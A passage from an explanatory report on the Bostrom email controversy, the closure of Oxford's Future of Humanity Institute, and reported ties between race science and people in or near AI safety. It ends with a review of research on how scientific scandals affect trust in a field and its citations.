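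Bostrom's defenders thought he was being honest when a more comforting answer would have served him better. One of them, commenting on Banu's post, asked whether it was Bostrom's job to lie about his view of "an ambiguous evidence base". Bostrom is not a geneticist, and he would have been wrong if he had written that science had ruled out a genetic contribution.

But Bostrom could have given the better and equally true answer that there was no good evidence for a genetic explanation. Although the passage accurately describes what he knows, it misleads readers about the state of the research. Leaving the matter to others "to debate" makes the two sides sound more evenly matched than they are. That is a fault in a public statement by a well-known philosopher, though it is not evidence that he secretly believes the genetic explanation.

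The passage on eugenics is easier to defend. Bostrom could expect a question about eugenics, since critics had already attacked his remarks on "dysgenic" pressures, though Vice treated the passage as a tangent. He describes liberal eugenics and says openly that he supports some of it. People who think parents should not choose their children's traits will dislike that answer.

### The reaction among effective altruists

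The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement and runs its forum, responded on 12 January in a one-paragraph post by its spokesman, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). The Centre said that effective altruism rests on the belief that "all people count equally", and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It rejected both his racist wording and what it called a "callous discussion" of ideas that had harmed Black people. It did not make clear whether it was condemning only the email or Bostrom's new statement as well.

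The most popular reply came the next morning from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He wrote that the Centre's paragraph was ambiguous, made a false claim with confidence and pretended to speak for a community that it did not represent. He ended by saying that little the Centre had produced had made him feel so badly represented or so alienated from effective altruism. A copy of the thread shows a score of 177 for Habryka's comment and 5 for the statement. The scores show that many established forum members disliked the statement, though they are not head counts, because the forum gives those members' votes more weight.

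EA Forum members did not all side with Bostrom. The forum's index page, *Bostrom apology*, lists Banu's criticism with a score of 231. A post by a member called Cinera, who was glad that Bostrom had not changed his stated beliefs under social pressure, scored 156. The general discussion thread drew over 200 comments.

Some people held parts of both views. A contributor to *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email* agreed with Cinera about social pressure, but said that someone who made such a crude statement about a group would be a poor choice to lead an institute concerned with the future of humanity. The contributor added that this was not a judgment of Bostrom in 2023. In *I support Bostrom*, another member argued that it was pointless to judge a man by an email he had sent as a student and had not endorsed on reflection. A reader who broadly agreed with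 that post said that if this was the best apology Bostrom could honestly have written, they thought less of him as a "grand strategist for humanity", because the apology might damage his work.

The last objection is practical and does not depend on what Bostrom believes about race. By 4 March another member had posted a call for him to step down as director. Opponents replied that a movement devoted to finding the truth should value candour above its relations with Oxford or any one donor. Much of the quarrel was therefore about how effective altruists should speak in public. Few of the critics or defenders said anything good about the email.

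Torres presented the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism. The email is poor evidence for that, because Bostrom wrote it years before anyone used the word "longtermism" and did not mention eugenics, future generations or who should have children. It is better evidence about the Extropians' list, where Bostrom, then a young member, evidently thought he could say such a thing among friends.

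### Oxford's investigation

Within days, Oxford told The Daily Beast that the university and its philosophy faculty were investigating. Although it had not finished investigating what Bostrom's views were, it said that it condemned "in the strongest terms possible the views this particular academic expressed".

The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for the institute. His staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but Ough's sources said the university refused to discuss it with anyone except Bostrom, the suspended director.

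The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom went back to work. He has since added part of the result to his online apology. Oxford told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist", that it did not think he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. It also praised his "deep and meaningful reflection" and noted that he had acknowledged the distress he had caused.

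The public knows this finding only from an extract that Bostrom chose, which has a gap in the middle, although Oxford has not disputed it. The extract answers the most serious charge against him. The investigators had months to question Bostrom, so their conclusion deserves more weight than a stranger's reading of a web page. But their conclusion is about Bostrom as he was in 2023. In the quoted passage, Oxford did not withdraw its condemnation of the email or discuss whether his remarks on genes were a fair account of the science.

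### Why the institute closed

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, eight months after clearing Bostrom, its director. The Center for Genetics and Society, which has long opposed human genetic enhancement, suggested in a comment, *End of the Future of Humanity*, that the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried might have affected Oxford's attitude. Bankman-Fried was a cryptocurrency billionaire and a donor to effective altruist causes whose company collapsed in November 2022. It is just as natural to suspect that Bostrom's email affected Oxford's attitude.

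Neither scandal can have started the Future of Humanity Institute's decline. In its closing statement, the institute wrote that the philosophy faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, about two years before Bankman-Fried's fall and more than two before the email resurfaced. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size.

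The institute did not lack money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that much of it went unspent because the faculty was slow to hire and then stopped hiring. He describes the final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it, and the staff jokingly called that number of emails one "Oxford".

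Sandberg also blames the institute, saying that it spent too little effort on university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and outgrew its informal way of running things. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, made similar complaints about Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021. According to Ough, he wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year.

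Other former staff disagreed about who was more at fault. When Pablo (2024) posted Sandberg's report on the forum, Carrick Flynn, who had sent the 308 emails, wrote, "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the institute in earlier years, replied that both sides had contributed to the breakdown. He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty had probably contributed more to the outcome than anything else. Both had been on the institute's side of the quarrel, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is more persuasive because it goes against his old employer's interest.

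The Global Priorities Institute, a longtermist research centre in the same faculty, was still open when Bostrom's institute closed, so a general dislike of longtermism among Oxford's philosophers would not explain much about the closure. Ough thought the Global Priorities Institute was less eccentric than Bostrom's and easier for other academics to understand.

The email could still have affected the faculty's final decision, in late 2023, not to renew the remaining contracts. That decision came a few months after Bostrom's return. Senior staff had been looking for a way to save the institute, whether by appointing a chief executive alongside Bostrom, moving it to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. Bostrom could not help with this while he was suspended. A former member of the institute also told Ough that the affair had further damaged its reputation.

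Bostrom says he asked Oxford whether the email had played any part in the closure, and the university said it had not, explaining that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted his account. This is only moderately good evidence that the email played no part, because a university that had just cleared a professor would be unlikely to tell him it was closing his institute over the same offence. The freeze is better evidence, because an institute that had been unable to hire freely for three years was already in serious trouble. The email probably made a rescue harder, but nobody has shown that the institute would have been rescued without it.

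Oxford has never publicly explained the freeze or the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure "after such consideration". In a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. Almost everything known about the dispute therefore comes from the institute's side.

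### Afterwards

Bostrom left Oxford. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would do with their lives if advanced AI went well, had come out shortly before the closure. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), he calls himself "a free man" and says he has had his fill of academia. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new institute for research on the long-term future in Stockholm. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at the institute almost from the start, went to Forethought, an Oxford non-profit with no ties to the university, where William MacAskill also works. Others took jobs at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

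The institute's largest team, which researched AI governance, had already left the university in 2021 to get away from the faculty's restrictions. It became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

Oxford also continued to work on the subject. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab to do "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The university put the lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff.

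## What other ties to race science have been reported, and how strong is the evidence?

Journalists and critics have reported several other ties between race science and people in or near AI safety. A tie can mean anything from arguing for a racial theory to renting the same conference hall as someone who does, so it helps to rank the kinds of involvement.

The most serious tie to race science is holding a hereditarian view about race, which has to be proved from the person's own words. Bostrom's email is an example, at least for what he thought about average IQ in 1996. Giving such a view a platform is less serious because organisers need not agree with their guests, though they choose them and usually know what they are famous for. Funding is less serious still when the money is for something unrelated, but paying for race science itself would be worse than any invitation. Sharing a venue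 may show only that two groups rented the same place, and merely knowing someone shows almost nothing.

### The Manifest conference

Manifest is a yearly festival about prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. According to the Manifest (2024) website, that year's hosts were Manifold, a start-up that runs such a market, and Manifund, a grant-making charity. About 600 people came to Lighthaven in Berkeley from 7 to 9 June.

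Lighthaven belongs to a company whose only member is the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning techniques. Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, manages the site. Its staff say they made a profit on the rental and let the organisers choose the speakers. Lightcone therefore mainly provided a venue, though one team member called the festival great and said he would have been willing to subsidise it. Other groups also rent Lighthaven. According to *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit*, that year's summit was due to open there two days after Manifest 2026 closed.

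The political writer Richard Hanania drew the most criticism of any speaker in 2024. HuffPost had reported in August 2023 that he wrote for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. He admitted it and renounced those views. But in May 2023 he had written on Twitter, under his own name, that America needed "more policing, incarceration, and surveillance of black people".

Critics objected to other speakers for different reasons. Jonathan Anomaly had written *Defending Eugenics*. The physicist Steve Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-screening company, had resigned as Michigan State University's vice-president for research in 2020 after campaigners accused him of promoting scientific racism, which he denied. Razib Khan, who writes about population genetics, had once sent a letter to the white-nationalist site VDare. Critics also objected to Brian Chau's remarks about race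 and to Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for people to have more children.

### The organisers' reasons

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, sent about forty of the sixty or so special invitations. He explained his choices a week later in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). Hanania had helped run a forecasting contest with Manifold and had written to an American regulator in support of another prediction market. Anomaly's talk on embryo screening had impressed Chen, and he liked the Collinses' books. He wanted Chau, who leads a group that favours faster AI development, to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. Another co-founder, Stephen Grugett, had invited Hsu and Khan.

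Chen said he did not endorse all his guests' views and found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful". He cared more about whether speakers had something to add than whether they had "no skeletons in their closet". He also pointed out that most of the programme had nothing to do with race or genes. The seven people whose invitations he defended were about an eighth of the 57 speakers on the website. At least seven other speakers work or write on AI safety, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. One of the seven he defended, Chau, was there to argue against the AI safety side.

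The organisers knew about the problem before the 2024 event. A speaker had withdrawn from the first Manifest in 2023 because of Hanania. Chen replied in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) that he knew about the controversy and had not invited Hanania lightly. He believed in second chances, and thought a company that hosts bets between people who disagree should run its conference on the same principle. Months before the 2024 event, he and his two fellow organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen worried that too many "edgy" guests would put reasonable people off, so he looked for others who were "warm, kind and gracious" to balance them.

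The organisers' documents therefore show that they knowingly gave a platform at Manifest to people with a record of offensive or hereditarian statements. The documents don't show that Chen shares those views, and his stated reason for inviting Hanania, support for prediction markets, is plausible.

### The Guardian's article and the defence in Quillette

On 16 June 2024 the Guardian published "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties", by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. The article described Manifest's speakers and reported that Bankman-Fried's bankrupt company, FTX, was suing to recover about $5 million from Lightcone and related bodies.

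Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) lists several errors in the Guardian article, which described Manifund as a prediction market and gave the wrong owner and registered agent for the company that holds Lighthaven. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that no FTX money went into buying the site and that he never received the request for comment the Guardian said he had ignored. The newspaper took nearly two days to make corrections. The claim about the purchase came from FTX's court complaint, so the Guardian was reporting one side of a lawsuit. Habryka says that FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million in grants but that the money paid for other things, including LessWrong.

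None of these mistakes concerned who had spoken at Manifest. An effective altruist complained at the time that effective altruists and rationalists on Twitter were talking almost entirely about the mistakes rather than the guests.

Quillette also objected to the Guardian grouping rationalists, who mostly fear advanced AI, with investors such as Marc Andreessen, who want to build it as fast as possible. It compared this to treating psychoanalysis and Austrian economics as one school because both came from Vienna. This is a fair criticism of the article's use of "TESCREAL", and others have made similar objections to the acronym.

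Quillette's defence of the speakers is less convincing. It pointed to Hanania's apology and said that his current beliefs were close to mainstream liberalism, but he had tweeted in favour of more surveillance of Black people as recently as 2023. It also said that calling Anomaly a "eugenicist" was the most disgraceful of the allegations, because readers would take the word to mean "Nazi". Some readers probably would, but Anomaly himself chose the word for the title of his article.

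### What attendees saw

The most detailed account of the atmosphere is *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer attended Manifest and two related events at Lighthaven and mostly had a very good time, but also met a sizeable group interested in "human biodiversity", or HBD, hereditarians' name for their claims about genetic differences between groups. Members of this group tested new acquaintances by mentioning an interest in "demographics" or using crude slang, to find out who was "one of us".

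The author applied the label "eugenics/HBD" to eight special guests across Manifest and LessOnline, a festival for bloggers held just before it, but does not name them or quote what they said. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like a monarchy, was not at Manifest but hosted an unofficial party for attendees at his house. According to the post, nearly everyone the author thought of as "vaguely racist" went, along with many people who were simply curious.

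This account is one person's impression, and it is hard to check because it is anonymous. The author later regretted including an example that seemed to link a particular speaker to antisemitism. But the account has some credibility because the author liked the event, criticised the Guardian's article and said they would probably go again.

A Black attendee who replied to Chen described something similar in milder terms. The attendee had nearly stayed away because of Hanania, and walked past a conversation in which someone asked Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee enjoyed the festival and found many of the "edgy" people friendly, but asked others not to assume that people who recoil from such speakers lack curiosity or rigour. In the same discussion, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank said they had not attended because of such guests.

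Public sign-ups on the schedule give a rough idea of how popular the disputed sessions were. One critic counted 279 for four Saturday talks, by Anomaly, Khan, the Collinses and a speaker on genetic enhancement. Each talk ranked first or second in its time slot. Together they accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the festival's 7,000 or so sign-ups, a total that also included meals and parties. Signing up for a talk on embryo screening is not a sign of racism, and some people go to hear speakers they disagree with. The figures suggest that genetics was a popular but minor theme of the festival.

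### Is it wrong to invite them?

Chen hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that the other side was human. His supporters added that a prediction market needs people with unusual opinions, since nobody can bet if everyone agrees. One of them, the writer Tracing Woodgrains, credited Hanania with telling a mostly right-wing audience where it was mistaken.

Critics replied that some opinions narrow the range of people who take part. In the discussion of the pseudonymous post, one member distinguished controversial beliefs from "exclusionary" ones. A physicist who rejects the many-worlds theory can argue with a believer on equal terms, but that is not so when the question is whether one of the people present belongs to a less intelligent race. A sceptic answered that almost any belief will put somebody off, and that an anti-nuclear activist might refuse to attend a conference with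 a supporter of nuclear power.

The sceptic is right that no sharp line exists. But the Black attendee, unlike the anti-nuclear activist, could not be sure of keeping their standing after losing the argument. An organiser who wants a wide range of views also has to consider the people who stay away.

### Later conferences

Manifest kept inviting the disputed speakers. David Thorstad, a philosopher and prominent critic of effective altruism, has listed them by year. According to Thorstad, the organisers changed Hanania's 2023 talk to a book signing after protests, but made him a special guest in 2024. Hanania and Hsu spoke in 2025, as did Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about race and IQ. Khan, Cremieux and Hsu spoke in 2026.

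Other records support parts of this list. The Manifest (2025) website listed Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux as having "good odds" of attending, along with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and researchers from AI companies. At the next festival, Hsu recorded an episode of his podcast, Manifold, before an audience, published as *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026* (Manifold, 2026). The podcast shares its name with the prediction market by coincidence. The episode's chapters cover ancient DNA, embryo screening and the state of universities.

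The announcement for that year, *Come to Manifest 2026* (2026), promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", but also let anyone host a session. The line-up gives no indication that the organisers adopted a rule against hereditarian speakers.

In the comments on *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, a member of the Lightcone team, which runs LessOnline, wrote that racism in someone's blogging would have been a reason not to invite them, and that Manifest was much more willing to invite people because they were popular. The pseudonymous attendee's figure of eight combines guests from both festivals, so it cannot show whether Lightcone followed this policy.

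### The Future of Life Institute's offer

The Future of Life Institute is a charity that campaigns and makes grants to address dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. In January 2023 the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo revealed that the institute had offered money to a foundation connected with Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. The institute wrote in a letter that it had "approved a grant in the amount of $100,000" and would pay promptly once the foundation was registered.

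In a statement, the Future of Life Institute says the proposal was for a media project related to its goals, and that it responded positively at first and wrote a letter of intent. It says further checks then showed that the foundation did not share its values. The institute paid nothing, and says it told the foundation in November 2022 that there would be no grant. It says a Swedish website first asked about the matter on 15 December.

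If those dates are right, the institute changed its mind before any journalist called. But "letter of intent" understates a letter that announced an approved grant, and the institute should have looked at the newspaper before sending it. The institute later said it had rejected the grant partly because Nya Dagbladet had endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live separately to preserve their cultures. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, grew up in Sweden, and his brother had written for the newspaper. Tegmark wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that his brother had only published some articles in the newspaper and had never been paid for them. Nobody has shown that this connection led to the offer.

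The institute's first public response made things worse. When Expo described the foundation as "pro-Nazi", the institute noted that the Swedish government had certified it, a strange point to emphasise about a foundation the institute had rejected for its values. The institute's critics also jumped to conclusions. The timeline in *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* includes a comment from the morning of 14 January in which a critic took the institute's "stonewalling" as a sign of something sinister. Tegmark replied that evening that he had just returned from his mother's memorial service.

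The institute offered funding and then withdrew it. The letter is good evidence of the offer and of careless vetting, but not of sympathy with the far right. The proposed project was not race science.

### Scott Alexander's private email

In February 2021, a former correspondent of Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, published an email that Alexander had apparently sent in 2014. It explained why he spent time reading neoreactionaries, the anti-democratic bloggers around Yarvin. The first reason was that HBD was "probably partially correct", or at least hard to disprove. The writer thought many related ideas had less support but deserved more investigation, and asked the recipient to keep the email secret.

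Alexander does not seem to have denied writing it, and even some of his defenders treat it as genuine. If it is, it shows that he found some hereditarian claims about groups likely in 2014, but not which claims he meant, how large he thought any difference was or what he believes now. He also published a very long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013, so reading these bloggers did not make him a neoreactionary.

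Thorstad's *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* discusses the email alongside Alexander's public writing, both on his current blog and earlier. Defenders called the post unfair because it opened with a private message whose context readers could not know. A commenter on the post asked why Alexander had reviewed Hanania's book without mentioning Hanania's racism, and why, if he no longer believed in HBD, he had never said so publicly. His silence is weak evidence of his views, since a writer may refuse to answer such questions on principle or to avoid another quarrel.

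Alexander's published work is better evidence of his views. In a January 2025 post, he argued that Richard Lynn's disputed estimates of very low average IQ in some poor countries were plausible. But he also argued that poor health and schooling could account for the scores, so the post does not commit him to a genetic explanation. The evidence as a whole suggests that he has held a hereditarian view at some point, and that he takes the subject more seriously than most scientists think it deserves.

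### Jeffrey Epstein

Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, was interested in transhumanism and eugenics. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that he had told scientists and others of a plan to spread his genes by having many women bear his children at his ranch in New Mexico. The article relied on the memories of people who had heard him describe the plan or knew of it, and found no evidence that he had carried it out.

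The Times also traced some of his gifts. In 2011 his charity gave $20,000 to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded. It also gave $100,000 towards Ben Goertzel's salary, according to Goertzel's résumé. Accepting money from a man with eugenic ideas is different from funding eugenics. Goertzel is also an odd representative of AI safety, because he rejects the field's main concern.

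In November 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives published thousands of documents from Epstein's estate. They include a 2016 exchange between Epstein and an AI researcher whose work he had helped to fund, about supposed racial differences in children's mental development. The Justice Department released more than three million further pages in January 2026. Scientists and technology executives appear throughout the files, some as friends and others only because a third person mentioned them. A name on a guest list shows at most that two people met, not what either thought about race. The documents confirm that Epstein cultivated people who worked on AI, but that alone does not show involvement in AI safety.

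### How common are these views?

No representative survey seems to have measured how many AI safety researchers, rationalists or effective altruists think races differ genetically in intelligence. The large surveys of effective altruists mainly cover causes, careers, donations and politics. About 70 per cent of respondents in 2019 placed themselves on the left or centre-left, which makes widespread sympathy with the far right unlikely but does not show what they believe about race and genetics. Respondents also choose whether to take part, and many do not work on AI.

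People have therefore relied on guesses. One forum member thought more than a tenth of those at Manifest were curious about HBD, but said to take the figure with "a major grain of salt". Even an accurate count would have covered only people who chose to attend a festival in Berkeley, and Chen estimated that only 15 to 25 per cent of them considered themselves effective altruists.

*EA should unequivocally condemn race science*, a post by an effective altruist, reports a trend over several years towards accepting or tolerating race science in the movement. The writer feels ashamed to mention the movement in polite company. The post is good evidence that some members object strongly, but one person's experience cannot establish a trend.

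### Distance from technical AI safety

Manifest's organisers run a prediction market and a grant-making charity, Manifund. They do not test AI models or study how the models work, and their festival took no money from effective altruist funders. Manifund does have a link to AI campaigning, because it handles the finances of Elmore's group, PauseAI US.

Lightcone is closer to the research. Besides LessWrong, it runs the AI Alignment Forum, where many technical researchers publish. The Future of Life Institute is closer still, because in 2015 it funded one of the first large rounds of AI safety grants with a donation from Elon Musk. Alexander does no technical research, but he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast of how AI might escape human control.

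Duncan argues that the distance between race science and AI safety is smaller than it looks, because people from the rationalist community now staff AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund the work. Many of them do, but a researcher who learned about AI risk on LessWrong may never have read anything about race there, and people who have never visited the site can check the methods. Nobody has identified a safety test or technical result that depends on a hereditarian claim.

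## Does a leader's disgrace damage a whole field?

People may trust AI safety less, or avoid it, because a well-known person in the field once wrote something racist, even though that does not affect whether a safety test works. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of damage in other sciences by running experiments on readers and counting citations. None of the studies described here covered AI safety or the effect of a racist statement, so applying them to this dispute takes some guesswork.

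Some scandals are about the work, such as invented data, and others are about the person, such as sexual harassment. Invented data are a reason to doubt the findings but harassment is not, so if researchers judged papers purely on merit, they would cite a harasser's work as often as before.

### What readers believe

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues asked 439 American students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, to rate unfamiliar scientific claims on a six-point scale. In one, a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the research or the scientist. The table shows how much each kind of attack changed the average rating, with a minus sign where support fell.

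| What readers learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this claim | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist had a financial interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

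Fraud in an earlier paper did as much harm as a serious flaw in the study itself. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that readers care more about a scientist's honesty and goodwill than about ability. But the comparison is not quite fair, because an official ethics committee had established the fraud, while the charge of sloppiness was only colleagues' opinion.

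*The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science* (2024) reports another experiment, with 1,246 German citizens, on whether distrust of one scientist spreads to others. People who read abusive comments about a scientist trusted that scientist less, but their trust in scientists in general and in scientific information did not fall. This finding may not apply to a leader's disgrace, because abuse is different from a proven scandal and "scientists in general" is a far larger group than a field with a few hundred members.

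### Scandals about the work

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined 1,104 withdrawn biomedical papers. They used keywords to find other people's papers on the same topics, and compared these with neighbouring papers in the same journal issues. The withdrawn papers lost 69 per cent of their citations, and the related papers lost 5.7 per cent, although their authors had done nothing wrong. When a withdrawal left the findings unreliable, fewer new papers appeared on the topic, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

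The effect on nearby papers depended heavily on the reason for the withdrawal. They lost nothing when the withdrawn findings were still sound, as in most cases of plagiarism or accidental double publication. When the findings were worthless, nearby papers lost 7.8 per cent if the cause was deliberate deception and nothing on average if it was an honest mistake. Fashionable topics, on which many papers had appeared recently, lost 14.4 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for the others.

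Scientists whose papers are withdrawn also lose citations to their other work. Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger reported in 2017 that the loss was about 10 per cent. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found in *The Retraction Penalty* (2013) that authors who reported the problem themselves had no such loss.

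Former collaborators also lose citations. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, studied 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found a scientist guilty of misconduct. They compared 856 innocent collaborators, who had written papers with the guilty scientists in the previous five years, with 1,149 similar researchers. Even excluding papers that the guilty scientist had co-written, other researchers cited the collaborators' work 8 to 9 per cent less than they would otherwise have done. The drop began a year before the office published its findings, perhaps because of rumours.

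Hussinger and Pellens call this stigma by "mere association", because the collaborators could not have known what would later be revealed. They took the idea from a study of Hollywood during the anti-communist scare, when actors who had worked with a blacklisted colleague found it harder to get film roles.

### Scandals about the person

*Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2023) is the largest study of personal misconduct. It covers 212 scientists at American research universities who were publicly accused of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Each accusation had some support, such as an official finding, an admission, a settlement or a resignation. The study compared the scientists' 10,697 earlier papers with others from the same journal issues. After the accusations, the scientists' papers received about 5 per cent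 fewer citations a year than they otherwise would have.

Most of the drop in citations came from people close to the accused. Former co-authors cited the accused 29 per cent less in their papers, and those co-authors' other collaborators did so 8 per cent less. Researchers further away did not measurably change how often they cited the accused, and coverage in a major newspaper made no difference. Widmann and colleagues infer that the news spreads mainly through professional contacts.

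They also found no measurable loss in fields where women had written less than a fifth of the papers, including computer science, mathematics and engineering. These fields differ from others in many ways, so their attitudes to sexual misconduct may not be the reason. The accused scientists' careers suffered more than their citations. Within a few years, 43 per cent had stopped publishing, compared with 25 per cent of similar scientists. The final version of the study covers 210 scientists and reaches the same main conclusions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?* (2025).

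*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 scholars accused of sexual misconduct, 15 accused of scientific misconduct and 142 similar scholars accused of neither. In the three years after the accusations, papers by scholars accused of sexual misconduct each received about two fewer citations a year, relative to the comparison scholars. The researchers detected no loss for those accused of scientific misconduct. The difference between the two accused groups was statistically significant only for papers with seven or fewer authors, where readers are more likely to notice a name.

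With 15 people in each group, one or two unusual cases could have produced this result. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Lu pointed out that the scholars accused of sexual misconduct had been cited more than the comparison group before the accusations, so the reaction may have been stronger because they were famous. Widmann and colleagues' much larger sample is a better guide. It suggests that personal misconduct harms a scientist about as much as scientific misconduct does, or slightly less.

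Maimone and colleagues also asked 240 academics to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to cite someone accused of misconduct. The ratings were 4.4 for sexual harassment and 2.4 for fabricating data. Academics' actual citations did not follow this pattern. Either academics do not know how they react to a personal scandal or they don't like to admit it, so a survey asking whether Bostrom's email had put them off AI safety might not reveal much.

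### Why people turn away

People may turn away from a field after a scandal because they doubt its members' competence or motives, fear for their own reputations, or keep hearing about the scandal from the field's opponents.

Doubts about competence seem to matter more to experts than to the public. Barnes and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists said a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the funding source did. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that related papers lost citations only when the retracted results were doubtful or false.

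Doubts about motives best explain the ordinary readers' reactions. A reader who cannot check a claim has to decide whether the scientist would lie about it, and past fraud or a financial interest is evidence that the scientist might. Such doubts may also explain why deliberate deception harms a field more than honest error does, since a field with one known cheat may have others.

The best evidence for fear of association comes from comparing company scientists with academics. Azoulay and colleagues expected company scientists to care less about their standing among academics and more about whether a line of research would lead to a product. After a paper was withdrawn, academics cited other papers on the same topic less often, while company scientists hardly cut back. If the topic had just become less promising, both groups should have cited it less. Widmann and colleagues found that citations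 to an accused co-author fell by 39 per cent in papers led by men and by 20 per cent in papers led by women. They think the men were trying to show that they had not been complicit.

This fear can make a field neglect good ideas. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the claim proved fraudulent, some researchers left the field, and South Korea cut its funding for stem cell research for five years. In 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims contained useful clues to other ways of making stem cells.

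The citation studies do not measure how opponents use a scandal, though opponents clearly find scandals useful. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine. Climate science offers a closer parallel to Bostrom's email. In 2009 someone hacked a British university and published climate scientists' private messages, which sceptics presented as proof of a conspiracy. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the messages reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, but mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Many of them were probably already inclined to distrust the scientists, and critics who already disliked AI safety may have reacted to Bostrom's email in the same way.

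### Where racist statements belong

If a chemist writes a racist email, it may mean that students should not have to work for the chemist, but it is no reason to doubt a boiling point the chemist measured. Much of AI safety is similar. Other researchers can repeat a test of whether a model deceives its users, whatever they think of the person who designed it.

But some people in the field also claim to speak for all humanity. They say which futures would be good, which losses would count as catastrophes and how much present people should give up for future ones. Applying Bostrom's definition of existential risk, for example, requires deciding what humanity's potential is. A person who holds one race in contempt is badly placed to decide this for everyone, so a racist statement reflects badly on that part of the work as well as on the person. It raises the same doubt about goodwill that seems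 to have influenced Barnes and colleagues' readers.

If a racist statement also misstates the evidence on race and intelligence, people have a reason to doubt the speaker's judgement on other uncertain questions. They don't have that reason when a speaker uses an offensive word to shock people.

Racist statements may therefore harm AI safety more than they would harm chemistry, but the harm would probably be mainly to AI safety's moral and political advice. If technical researchers react as the biomedical researchers did, they will keep using findings that are still sound.

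### A small field with famous founders

AI safety was for years a small field in which many people knew its founders personally. Widmann and colleagues' figures suggest that a disgraced founder would lose a larger share of citations in such a field than in a large one. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers who all cite the founder equally often, 20 have written papers with the founder, another 50 have written with one of those 20, and the remaining 30 are further away. If each group reacted to a disgrace as the American scientists did, the founder would lose about 10 per cent of the citations from within the field. If the field grew to 2,000 people, with the same 20 co-authors and 200 people one step further out, the loss would fall to about 1 per cent.

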